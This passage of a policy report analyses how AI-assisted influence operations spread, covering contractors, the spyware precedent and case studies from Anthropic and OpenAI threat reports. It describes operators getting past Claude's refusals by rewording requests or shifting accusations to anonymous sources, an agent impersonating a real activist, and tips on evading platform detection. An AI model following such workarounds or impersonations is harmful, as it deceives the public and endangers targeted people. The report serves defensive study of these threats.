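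Companies with closed models can also learn from their users. Lambert suggests in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that training directly on user feedback could give closed developers a clear technical lead. A popular assistant has far more conversations in a day than Hackenburg and colleagues needed to build their reward model. Most of those conversations don't reveal whether the user's opinion changed, but the company could ask users or watch what they do next. Someone who downloads a model gets none of this continuing feedback.

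Developers can also keep their strongest models from the public so that rivals can't collect the models' answers and train on them. Anthropic has found no attempts to distil Claude Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public.

How long these advantages last depends partly on money. Lambert expects economics to shape the future of open models more than technical ability does, because developers need revenue to train their next models. If Moonshot or DeepSeek stopped publishing its best models and sold access to them instead, the gap would probably widen, and newcomers would have to go back to using disguised accounts or settle for older models.

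## How do skilled people and private contractors carry the methods abroad?

A government can download a capable model in an afternoon, but it still needs someone who knows how to run an influence operation. Governments that lack such people have usually hired them directly or paid a contractor. Both practices predate today's AI, and they helped phone spyware capability spread from a few states to about a hundred.

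### What an experienced person knows

Much of the skill is knowing how platforms catch fake accounts. LKM Company, the French agency with about 70 invented news websites, seems to have lacked this knowledge. It registered the sites within ten weeks and ran them all on shared hosting, so Anthropic could tie them to a single operator. It created most of its at least 250 commenting accounts in June and July 2025. On 11 September the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Anyone who had seen platforms delete a few earlier networks would probably have spread this activity over many months and several hosting companies.

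People have little reason to write such lessons down, since a record could incriminate them and would go out of date whenever a platform changed its detection software. Client contacts are just as personal. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), a study of middlemen in the spyware trade that drew on interviews with brokers and researchers, found that a middleman may be one person who wins business through private relationships. If that person changes employer or country, the clients may well follow.

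Operators are starting to put some of this knowledge into files for AI agents to use. Anthropic found operators whose agents reused the same documents across hundreds of sessions. These documents contained lists of banned words, approved sources and rules for avoiding detection. The people producing the content didn't need to know one another, and one operator was building a course to teach the workflow. A newcomer could copy such files as easily as they could copy a model, but would still need someone to update them as platforms improve their detection.

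### Former spies for hire

The best-known case of intelligence staff selling their skills abroad is Project Raven, a hacking unit that worked for the United Arab Emirates. In 2019 Reuters revealed that more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives had joined it and helped the Emirates spy on other governments, militants and human rights activists. The American contractor CyberPoint employed them at first, and the Emirati company DarkMatter later took over. In 2021 three former American intelligence and military staff agreed to pay more than $1.68 million to resolve criminal charges over hacking work for the Emirates. Project Raven was a spying operation, so it is only indirect evidence about persuasion, but it shows that a rich state can buy experience that would take years to develop at home.

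Scott-Railton (2022), in *John Scott-Railton Delivers Testimony to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, told the US Congress that less than 20 years earlier only a small group of states could hack phones without the owner noticing. Spyware companies now sell that ability to "pay-to-play" governments, which have money but few specialists of their own. Many of the companies' developers used to work for the intelligence services of American allies. The committee had proposed that American intelligence hackers wait 30 months before working for a foreign spyware company. Scott-Railton wanted a lifetime ban, arguing that nobody would let a nuclear weapons scientist work for a potential adversary after three years.

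Israeli veterans have moved into influence work as well as spyware. For *Team Jorge* (Andrzejewski, 2023), journalists posed as agents of an African leader who wanted to postpone an election. "Jorge" offered to do the job for about 6 million euros. The journalists identified him as Tal Hanan, who, according to his company's website, had served in a bomb disposal unit of the Israeli special forces. In a 2015 brochure, he promised a team of former intelligence and special forces personnel from five countries. The first eight weeks of research would cost $160,000, plus $40,000 for travel.

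Hanan's main tool controlled more than 30,000 fake profiles. An associate said one operator could handle 300, so using them all at once would have taken about 100 people. In 2022 the tool could already write ten tweets attacking the government of Chad in 12 seconds. To test the network, the journalists had it spread a rumour that a famous emu called Emmanuel had died. They then traced the accounts that took part and linked the network to about 20 campaigns around the world. Hanan boasted of working on 33 presidential elections and winning 27, but Andrzejewski found this hard to verify. Hanan denies any wrongdoing.

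### What became of Cambridge Analytica

Hanan had pitched his services to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that became notorious in 2018 for using data taken from Facebook. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic, had built a personality quiz that about 300,000 people used. The quiz also collected data about their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people in all. Kogan gave the company data on some 30 million American voters, which it used to predict their personalities and political views.

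The company closed within weeks of the scandal, but its staff quickly found new employers:

- Mark Turnbull, who had run its political work outside the United States and Britain, started Auspex International in London with seven members of his old team. The business news site PYMNTS reported in July 2018 that the firm already had a contract in an unnamed African country. It planned to use its predecessor's methods in Africa and the Middle East, according to City A.M.'s *Meet Auspex International*.
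- In the United States, its former head of product, Matt Oczkowski, led a new company called Data Propria, which also employed its former chief data scientist, according to Quartz's *Scandal-ridden Cambridge Analytica is gone*.
- Several of its leaders had set up another company, Emerdata, in August 2017. Fortune's *Cambridge Analytica Could Be Reborn Under a Different Name* (2018) suggested that they might simply carry on under that name or another.

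It is much less clear that these people took an effective method with them. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reviewed 700 terabytes of the company's material. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) concluded that most of the company's methods were well known and that it relied largely on free software any data scientist could download. The company advertised more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults, which the regulator thought was probably an exaggeration. The largest file the regulator listed held about 3,000 on each of 100 million people. The company's predictions worked fairly well for people whose data had helped to build the models, but were probably much less accurate for everyone else. Some of the company's own staff also doubted the predictions.

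In testimony to the US Senate in May 2018, the political scientist Eitan Hersh questioned whether persuasion based on such predictions worked. Others have defended the company by saying that it did nothing new and that Barack Obama's campaigns had used similar data. Briant, in *Professor Emma L Briant report on Cambridge Analytica*, replied that its chief executive, Alexander Nix, had boasted of advancing the technique and "can't have it both ways". Her criticism of his honesty is fair, but his boasts don't show that the advances were real. The later experiments on personalisation found an average gain of less than half a point, which also supports the sceptics.

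The company had nevertheless sold its services in about 60 countries, according to Andrzejewski, and Turnbull's team found a new client within weeks of starting up. So a business can win clients abroad through its contacts and reputation, whether or not its product works.

### Spyware as a precedent

Commercial spyware is the closest precedent because governments once had to develop it themselves and can now buy it from private firms. *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?* (Feldstein and Kot, 2023) reports that at least 74 governments bought spyware or tools for extracting data from seized phones between 2011 and 2023. Of these, 44 were autocracies and 30 were democracies, and 56 bought from firms based in or connected to Israel.

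Intelligence agencies give higher figures, presumably because they know about sales that never became public. Michael Casey, then head of American counterintelligence, told Breaking Defense (2025) that nearly 100 countries had bought advanced phone spyware. SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency also put the number of states with commercial hacking software at about 100 in April 2026, up from 80 in 2023, an increase of about seven a year.

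The number of suppliers is harder to count. Graham, Roberts and Bansal (2025), in *Mythical Beasts*, list 561 entities in 46 countries between 1992 and 2024, but the total includes investors and individuals. Of the 130 entities added in their latest update, 55 were individuals, 34 were investors and only four were companies selling their own spyware. They also found that founders often later started other firms, and that companies changed their names and moved between countries.

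The spyware industry has survived the loss of leading companies. Germany's FinFisher became insolvent, and Italy's Hacking Team never recovered from a 2015 breach that exposed its emails and source code. Feldstein and Kot found that the two companies' customers moved to competitors such as NSO Group and Cytrox. Sellers also provide training, updates and technical support to make up for the skills their customers lack. Graham and colleagues identified ten middlemen that sold NSO's Pegasus spyware to government buyers in Mexico, apparently under contracts that hid both the product and its maker.

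Spyware is an imperfect comparison for influence work. The best spyware depends on undiscovered flaws in phone software, which are expensive to find and become useless to the spyware maker once the manufacturer fixes them. An influence contractor can start with a free model, so the influence trade should be easier to enter. Some of the best-known spyware companies also appear to sell only to governments, while an influence contractor such as an advertising agency can sell to anyone, including a political party, a mining company or a rich individual.

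The most important difference between spyware and influence contracting is that spyware customers can see whether the product works, because the target's messages appear on the screen. An influence contractor's customers mostly see numbers that the contractor supplies. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but says it is still uncertain whether those campaigns influence public opinion. A contractor can therefore stay in business for years without persuading anyone, so growth in the number of contractors does not show that effective persuasion is spreading at the same rate.

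### The contractors of 2026

The market for influence was already busy before chatbots. *Industrialized Disinformation* (Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard, 2021) counted more than 65 firms that had offered influence services since 2018 and traced almost $60 million of spending on them since 2009. Actual spending was surely much higher, because that figure includes only contracts that became public.

Anthropic's report of September 2026 shows how such firms now use AI. LKM had Claude write original articles and rewrite those of legitimate journalists, always in the same format, and signed them with the names of invented reporters. It sometimes turned one news story into versions with opposite political slants for different audiences, and it added political angles to stories that had none. Its main targets were the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

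Anthropic's conclusion that LKM changed sides according to who was paying is plausible, but Anthropic could not identify any customers. LKM might instead have published for every side to build up websites and sell advertising on them, and it did write the articles to rank well in search engines. The 318 mostly pro-government articles about Congo look more like paid work, but they made up less than 4 per cent of the 8,913 that Anthropic counted.

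BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Istanbul company whose platform profiled voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies, was selling a more complete product. It advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem" but publicly presented the platform as a defence against disinformation. The package included the thousand or so fake accounts, a news site called Malaysia Pulse, and dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. When Claude refused some of the work, the operator reworded the requests and tried again.

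Customers of BBS could also set how many artificial views each target received. Anthropic saw a request for a million views for the account of Malaysia's prime minister, but the request doesn't show that he or his staff knew about it. A client who sees those views on the dashboard could easily mistake them for views by real people. BBS also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

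Israel's government has hired contractors to influence what AI assistants say. Its $46.5 million contract with Clock Tower X, a company owned by Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, includes work to shape chatbots' answers, according to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026). Israel also paid Piro Inc. to run a think tank that published 124 largely AI-written reports in nine days. This is evidently the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which Orr Bueno's *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (2026) describes as a fake American think tank whose reports had no named authors.

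ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI search engine Perplexity have all cited the reports. This gives an outsider some influence over popular assistants.

### What the client is paying for

A contractor can start quickly because it already has staff, software and sometimes accounts. LKM set up its whole network of websites in ten weeks, and Hanan's 30,000 profiles were ready before a client called. A ministry starting from nothing would have to hire people, create accounts and wait until the accounts looked authentic.

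Contractors also put distance between the client and the work. A French media consultant told Andrzejewski's team that several middlemen usually handle such a deal and that none of them knows who is ultimately paying. But American law requires people who do political work for foreign governments to register, and Israel's contracts became public through filings at the US Justice Department. Each extra employee or middleman could also leak. A disgruntled worker apparently exposed GoLaxy's files, former staff exposed Cambridge Analytica, and an NSO employee stole the company's source code. Using contractors therefore reduces the risk that a client's own mistakes will expose it, but increases the risk that someone else's will.

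Contractors can make up for a client's lack of skill by doing the work or teaching the client to do it. The Citizen Lab's *BlackCore’s Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) describes an Israeli firm that trained government employees in Angola and supervised them as they launched an influence operation. Such training transfers the methods more lastingly than a campaign run by the contractor, because the employees keep what they learned when the contract ends.

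### Will AI put the contractors out of business?

If Angola's officials can run the next operation themselves, they may no longer need BlackCore. AI could also let people do without contractors, even if they haven't taken a training course. In rural Bangladesh, one person used 29 Claude accounts and a simple program to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in support of the Awami League, a party that has been out of power since 2024. Anthropic found no sign that the party had paid for the work or directed it. Iranian institutions and an operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates also used Claude to run their own operations.

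Firms or marketers seem to have run only three of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report, so a contractor isn't always necessary. But Anthropic might miss a client who gives a contractor instructions in person, and it could count a contractor with ten clients as one operation.

Spyware offers some evidence that free tools can replace contractors. Feldstein and Kot describe a Pakistan-based hacking group that downloaded a free spying program and lightly modified it instead of buying a commercial one. Investigators also have more trouble telling groups apart when many use the same program. But free tools were already spreading when the number of states buying commercial hacking software rose by a quarter between 2023 and 2026. The free tools seem to have served new users more than they took customers from the best suppliers.

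AI has also allowed ordinary businesses to enter the market. A Kenyan marketer used Claude to write political posts in batches of 50, most of them praising a minister or attacking the opposition, and used the same template to promote shops. Someone who already writes advertising copy can now write political posts too, at almost no extra cost. Even governments with plenty of their own skill hire contractors, as Israel's contract shows.

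AI will therefore probably enlarge the market while making some of its products nearly worthless. Few clients will keep paying much for posts they could generate themselves, and AI agents may soon replace operators who each managed 300 profiles. Contractors can still sell aged accounts, access to journalists, a company name that isn't the client's, and advice on avoiding detection. Prices for simple campaigns should fall, which would bring in smaller parties and poorer governments as customers.

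### Elite researchers or ordinary programmers?

None of the contractors in Anthropic's report needed a scientist who could build a frontier model. BBS built its dashboards with Claude Code, a programming assistant, so Claude supplied part of the software skill as well as the text. The program behind the Bangladeshi operation was a script called "fake_news_3.py". AI can also replace some language skills. A Chinese operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to hold recruitment conversations in Syrian dialect for several days, and the model translated replies as they arrived.

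Elite researchers matter at an earlier stage, when the models are created. If a few leading engineers moved from California to Abu Dhabi or Paris, they could help a middle power build a better national model, but an influence contractor there could already download a Chinese one. Building a reward model that picks persuasive replies takes more expertise than writing a script, but a mainly academic team has done it, so a contractor could probably hire a competent machine-learning engineer to do the same.

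A former member of a platform's security team might be more useful to a contractor than a famous AI researcher, because they would know which patterns reveal fake accounts. The waiting period proposed for American intelligence hackers would not apply to former platform security staff or to advertising agency employees.

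## Who is using AI in influence campaigns, and how well is it working?

Governments, state broadcasters, party supporters and an exile movement have also used chatbots directly in influence operations, rather than through contractors. Most public knowledge of their work comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which investigate the accounts they ban and publish some of what they find. The companies can describe in detail what operators asked for, but know much less about whether the results reached or persuaded anyone.

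### How the Breakout Scale works

Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo devised in 2020. A higher category means that content has travelled further from the accounts that first posted it:

- **Category One:** it stays in one community on one platform.
- **Category Two:** it appears in several communities on one platform, or in one community across several platforms.
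- **Category Three:** it reaches several communities on several platforms.
- **Category Four:** news outlets or broadcasters carry it.
- **Category Five:** politicians, celebrities or other prominent people respond to it or pass it on.
- **Category Six:** it leads to a policy response, violence or some other concrete action.

A single story that spreads widely can be enough to give an influence operation a high rating, but this rarely happened in 2024. None of the five operations covered in Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* was rated above Category Two.

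The scale measures how far content spreads, not whether anyone believes it. A widely mocked hoax can rate higher than a private conversation that changes someone's vote. This makes the scale a poor fit for chatbots, which in experiments had their strongest effects in one-on-one conversations.

### The Emirates and Iran

One person ran an influence operation that Anthropic links, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator gave Claude a persona called "Deadshot" and used the same file of instructions in hundreds of sessions. The file described a plan to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide. The operator also managed a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts. The network's apparent independence was its "greatest strategic asset", according to an internal report.

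Much of the work targeted a few officials instead of the public. The operator compiled dossiers on UN human rights experts who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan, where a civil war is under way. It also had files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists. The operator set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one and published reports under its name. It also used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights group to write speeches, which were not to mention the Emirates, for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council as independent witnesses.

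The results are unclear. The overview in Anthropic's report refers to testimony delivered in a live session of the council, but the case study says the company can't confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three because it ran on several social media platforms, so the rating has little to do with the speeches, whose audience would have been diplomats.

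The three Iranian institutions that used Claude to draft campaign plans and doctrine had much larger ambitions. They are a cultural organisation belonging to the culture ministry, a propaganda office in the city of Mashhad, and the Bina Cultural Observatory. They produced material in six languages, including Urdu, Malay and Spanish, and planned to work in 20. During the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, they attributed false claims to Western research institutes such as RAND and Brookings. The cultural organisation's operator wrote that the role of its attachés abroad should be "not to be the narrator, but the director" of such stories.

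The Mashhad office ran what it called a content factory, in which dozens of activists rewrote the security services' public reports under the names of people with no visible link to those services. It paid to promote the results on more than 100 channels, all on Iranian platforms. The channels Anthropic observed on one of these platforms, Eitaa, served Persian speakers inside Iran. So the Category Three rating is better evidence of domestic propaganda than of success with the foreign audiences in the plans.

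Iran also uses AI quite openly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Iran's Trolling Caught the U.S. Off Guard. Here's How to Push Back* describes satirical memes, AI-generated videos and jokes from Iranian embassies during the same war. When President Trump demanded that Iran open the Strait of Hormuz, it replied, "We've lost the keys." Jessica Brandt, who wrote the article and used to run the American intelligence centre that tracked foreign influence, regards such posts as a serious effort to undercut American soft power. Reports on covert operations leave them out because Iran does not hide that it sent them.

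### A radio station and four newsrooms

The Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic worked from the capital, Bangui. Anthropic believes this person was the local media coordinator for Politology, an organisation that grew out of the Wagner Group's influence work and that Russia's foreign intelligence service reportedly took over in late 2023. Every day the operator gave Claude a topic and pro-Russian and anti-French talking points, which Claude turned into scripts for Radio Lengo Songo. The operator also told Claude to remove any phrasing that might sound machine-written.

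The operation also got its material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training course for journalists in return for airtime. It kept files on opposition politicians, and it forged documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry. Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them, so the operator attributed the accusations to anonymous sources. Local news outlets carried some of the station's content, which helped put the operation in Category Four.

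Anthropic also banned four accounts belonging to people who used Claude to produce material for Russian state media. They included the former Sputnik Moldova editor, a contractor who wrote articles for Sputnik's Spanish-language service, and an employee who prepared captions and voiceover scripts for live television. One operator told Claude to remove its warnings that claims were unverified and to present everything as confirmed. Anthropic matched some of Claude's text to published material, which ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that went out on air. Anthropic did not rate these four cases.

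### An exile movement and two local operators

The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, or MEK, is an exile movement that opposes the Iranian government. At least four people who work for its political wing's media outlets shared an AI agent called Viktor, built on Claude. They had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then told it that it was now that person. The agent held live political conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran, who apparently didn't know an AI was involved.

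The network also analysed nearly 52,000 messages from these conversations to write psychological profiles of dozens of people. It collected information from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history. These records would endanger the people in them if the Iranian authorities obtained them.

This case resembles the persuasion experiments more than any other on record, except that the activist's contacts thought they were talking to someone they knew rather than a stranger. That should make a message more persuasive, but nobody has measured whether these people changed their minds or did anything differently. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because its public material circulated mainly through the movement's own television, radio and social media accounts. The private conversations could not have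 raised the rating, however well they worked.

The lone operator in Bangladesh automated almost everything. Software turned the false stories Claude wrote into audio and video and scheduled them on YouTube a month or more ahead. The operator wanted the stories to be simple "so even village people understand" and aimed them at rural Awami League supporters with limited literacy. The stories were poorly suited to winning over opponents, so their purpose was probably to keep supporters loyal and angry.

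Anthropic put this operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. But it found no evidence of an audience beyond those channels, which sounds closer to Category Two. A movement with satellite television also rated lower than one man with a script, which is odd. A difference of one category therefore shouldn't carry much weight.

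In Kenya, the marketer's posts praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices and claimed that the opposition was breaking up before the 2027 election. The posts spread only among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform, which made this a Category One operation.

### Seven false journalists and a research centre

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that invented journalists. The Russian group appears to have controlled the Social Research Center through a made-up persona, Mia Clark. The centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). It hired local researchers, who seem to have worked in good faith, unaware that their employers were Russian.

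The group's fakes were cruder. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, it released a recording of a supposed employee of the state water company saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. Johnson reports that the Bolivian government denied the claim. In Ecuador, the group circulated fake recordings of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians.

The operation got its Category Five rating because of a hoax in Peru. The Russians told their superiors that they had posed as a regional education authority and emailed schools in Lima, asking them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera is a hero to some Ukrainian nationalists, but many Poles revile him because his movement killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found that a Peruvian outlet had reported one such event.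 After a Polish news report followed, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country.

This is the highest rating OpenAI has given, but it is poor evidence of what AI can do. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their bosses, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to make campaign material. People can also write a fake email to a school without a language model. The Russians may not have caused everything they described. They also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

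AI contributed more to the Iranian operation. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the war and to write to editors as seven invented journalists. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of these articles. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. Some articles needed no editor's approval because they appeared in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can post. The operators' social media comments did worse and rated only Category Two.

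Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write English natural enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which they would have found much harder a few years ago. OpenAI thinks a contractor probably ran the operation, though it couldn't identify one.

In the table, the ratings of the last two operations are OpenAI's and the others are Anthropic's.

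| Actor | Main tasks given to AI | Reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operator, Central African Republic | Radio scripts, staff management, forged documents | Daily FM broadcasts and local news outlets | 4 |
| Operator linked to Emirati officials | Speeches, reports, dossiers | Several social media platforms | 3 |
| Three Iranian institutions | Campaign plans, doctrine, personas, posts | Mainly channels on Iranian platforms | 3 |
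| Awami League supporter, Bangladesh | False stories and headlines | Video channels on three platforms | 3 |
| MEK-aligned network | Impersonation, profiling, posts | The movement's own media | 2 |
| Marketer in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | Fake accounts and local influencers | 1 |
| Russian state media staff | Articles, captions, scripts | Telegram, news sites and television | Not rated |
| Russian group targeting Latin America | Mostly reports to superiors | Press coverage and a politician's response | 5 |
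| Iranian false journalists | Articles, pitches to editors, comments | About a dozen news outlets | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

### Other people's audiences

Most of the content in these cases attracted hardly any real readers. Nearly all the exceptions used an audience that someone else had already built, whether or not the outlet belonged to a state. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and Bot Mutiny reports that those that placed stories in real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

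Nimmo made this point in 2024, when he was investigating influence operations for OpenAI. According to LAist, he said AI could increase output and improve translations but did not solve the main problem of getting content in front of people in a way that seemed credible.

A state broadcaster's audience is also a misleading measure of what AI adds. Radio Lengo Songo would have broadcast pro-Russian scripts even if people had written all of them. Claude saved the operator time and may have improved the scripts, but the station already had an audience.

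The highest-rated cases from the two companies may come from the same organisation. OpenAI did not name the group behind the Latin American operation, but its members asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. If they worked for Politology, the most successful users of AI on record already had years of experience and contacts before they used it. That would be a reason to doubt that AI gives newcomers the same reach.

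Operators also borrow prestige. In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles on the institute's website were copies of other people's work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that at least three of the institute's listed experts had never heard of it. The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts, but OpenAI's models did not generate the website's content. Copying professors' articles was presumably easier than generating new ones, and the copies were already written to an academic standard.

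Influence campaigns can now also reach people through AI assistants. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-generated video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The article argues that this gives a falsehood more credibility than any social media post could. That may be right for someone who asks an assistant whether a rumour is true, but the damage depends on how many people ask.

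### Production, persuasion and power

The title of DiResta's October 2026 article names production, persuasion and power, and distinguishing the three helps to sort this evidence. An operation may produce more or better material without persuading anyone. It may also gain some power over events without changing what most people believe.

The evidence that AI helps campaigns produce content is strong. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) studied several campaigns and found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production. Researchers had also expected it to make operations more sophisticated. OpenAI concluded that its two October cases closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier. The Iranian articles are the best example of AI improving quality as well as quantity.

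On persuasion there is almost nothing. Neither company surveyed the people who heard the broadcasts or read the articles.

An operation's power is harder to judge, because it can affect politics without persuading many people. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren discuss their study of 11 false stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The stories came from a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516, which claimed that he or his wife had bought luxuries such as a yacht, a Bugatti and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Few posts about Zelenskyy had used the word "yacht" before, so the researchers could trace that story by counting posts on X that contained both his name and the word. On average, a story accounted for about 8 per cent of all posts about Zelenskyy on X in the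 week after it appeared.

Linvill says this matters because policymakers may mistake what people are talking about for what they believe. That is plausible, though the study measured only the conversation. The word count also includes people who mentioned the yacht to mock the story, and the 11 stories were well documented, so the sample may exclude fabrications that got little attention. The result doesn't show how much AI contributed, but it does show that a campaign can take over part of a public conversation even if it changes nobody's mind.

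The Bolivian hoax may have worked in a similar way. A government that has to deny a water shutdown during protests loses time and attention, whether or not many people believed the recording. The effect in Poland was much smaller, because one politician only suggested an entry ban.

### What the companies miss

Each company sees only the use of its own models. Anthropic learned of the Kenyan marketer through a tip from OpenAI, which had caught the same activity on its own service. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that made its videos with other companies' AI tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. One company may therefore describe only part of an operation, and adding up two companies' cases could count the same operator twice.

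The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse, so ordinary operations are probably cruder and reach even fewer people. Early bans, however, make operations look less effective than they might have been. In several cases Anthropic closed the accounts before the operation could build an audience, so nobody knows how far it would have got. The size of both effects is unknown, so the published cases can't be used to estimate a success rate.

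The most capable operators may be missing from the public evidence. American companies could not have seen the agents that Iran and China ran on downloaded Chinese models. GoLaxy's plans became public only through a leak. The Russians behind the Latin American operation, by contrast, wrote about their secret work in an American chatbot that their country isn't allowed to use. Linvill told NPR that they were underlings looking for a shortcut and that this helped get them caught. A more disciplined service would use a private model and leave no such record.

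Commercial interests are another reason to read company reports with care. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) exposed accounts, probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT to stir up American opposition to data centres, among other things. OpenAI depends on data centres and benefits if people associate that opposition with China. The operation looks real, given details in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) such as requests for code to automate logins. But the campaign achieved "basically nothing", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* (2026), so it would be a mistake to conclude that China created the opposition.

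There are also fewer people to check the companies' findings. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) and Jackson and Hendrix note that the US government has cut back its work on foreign influence campaigns. As early as 2024, Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University warned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* against reading too much into a single OpenAI report.

### A minimum count

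These gaps matter less for the question of who has access, because a company that misses operators can only undercount them. The nine operations in Anthropic's report came from Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe, and their targets were on six continents. The operators include state institutions with dozens of staff and one person in a rural district of Bangladesh. So AI is already used for influence operations well beyond the United States and China, including by people with very little money.

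The rise in OpenAI's highest rating, from Two in 2024 to Five in 2026, is weaker evidence than it seems that these operations are getting more effective. The operation in Category Five made little use of AI for its content, and Johnson reports that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rate above Two. Even American intelligence has trouble isolating AI's role. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cites people familiar with its findings, who said before the midterm elections of November 2026 that Russia was the most aggressive country online and that China and Iran were also active. It wasn't clear whether any of the three was using AI to plan large campaigns against that election.

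Social media companies could learn more about the effects of influence campaigns by surveying users. When they discover a network of fake accounts, they know which users saw its posts, and they could compare those users with similar people who didn't. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who follow political accounts differ from people who don't, but it would still be better evidence of persuasion than view counts.

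## Which parts of the capability are hard to copy?

Good models are now cheap, and private data does little to make an argument more persuasive, so only two of the capability's four components, staff and channels, might stay scarce. Two theories of how technology spreads help assess whether staff will, although one is about armed forces and the other about whole economies.

### Money and organisation

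In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that money and organisational change decide who adopts a military innovation. The money needed depends on what each unit costs and whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. The organisational change needed depends on how much an armed force must alter its recruitment, training and habits to use the innovation well. Horowitz expects organisations to change more easily if they are young, pay for experiments and define their job broadly. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both money and organisational change, so few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing costs little, but long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it, while some younger groups did.

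AI persuasion is closer to the second case. Civilian companies make the models, and a conversation on an open model can cost less than a cent. Most of the difficulty should therefore be organisational. A ministry where a superior must approve every post can't let AI agents reply to strangers in hundreds of discussions at once. If a ministry rewards its staff for writing reports, they will use AI to write reports, which is mostly what the Russian group in Latin America did with ChatGPT.

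On this theory, small newcomers should often adopt AI persuasion before large, old bureaucracies do. The evidence is mixed. IntelEye, founded in 2023, was among the first to use autonomous agents, but so were state-backed groups in Iran and China.

### A broad base of skill

Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain more from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, by putting them to ordinary use across many industries than by inventing them first. Spreading a technology this widely takes decades and a large supply of competent engineers. In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States gained more from new machine tools because it had more mechanical engineers who could use them in ordinary factories.

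Ding's theory applies less directly to influence operations, since a few dozen skilled people can run one. It may apply more to defence, because newspapers, election offices and political parties across the country have to recognise and answer a foreign campaign, and each needs someone who understands the tools. A government could therefore become good at influencing other societies long before its own can resist such campaigns well.

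### Three kinds of adopter

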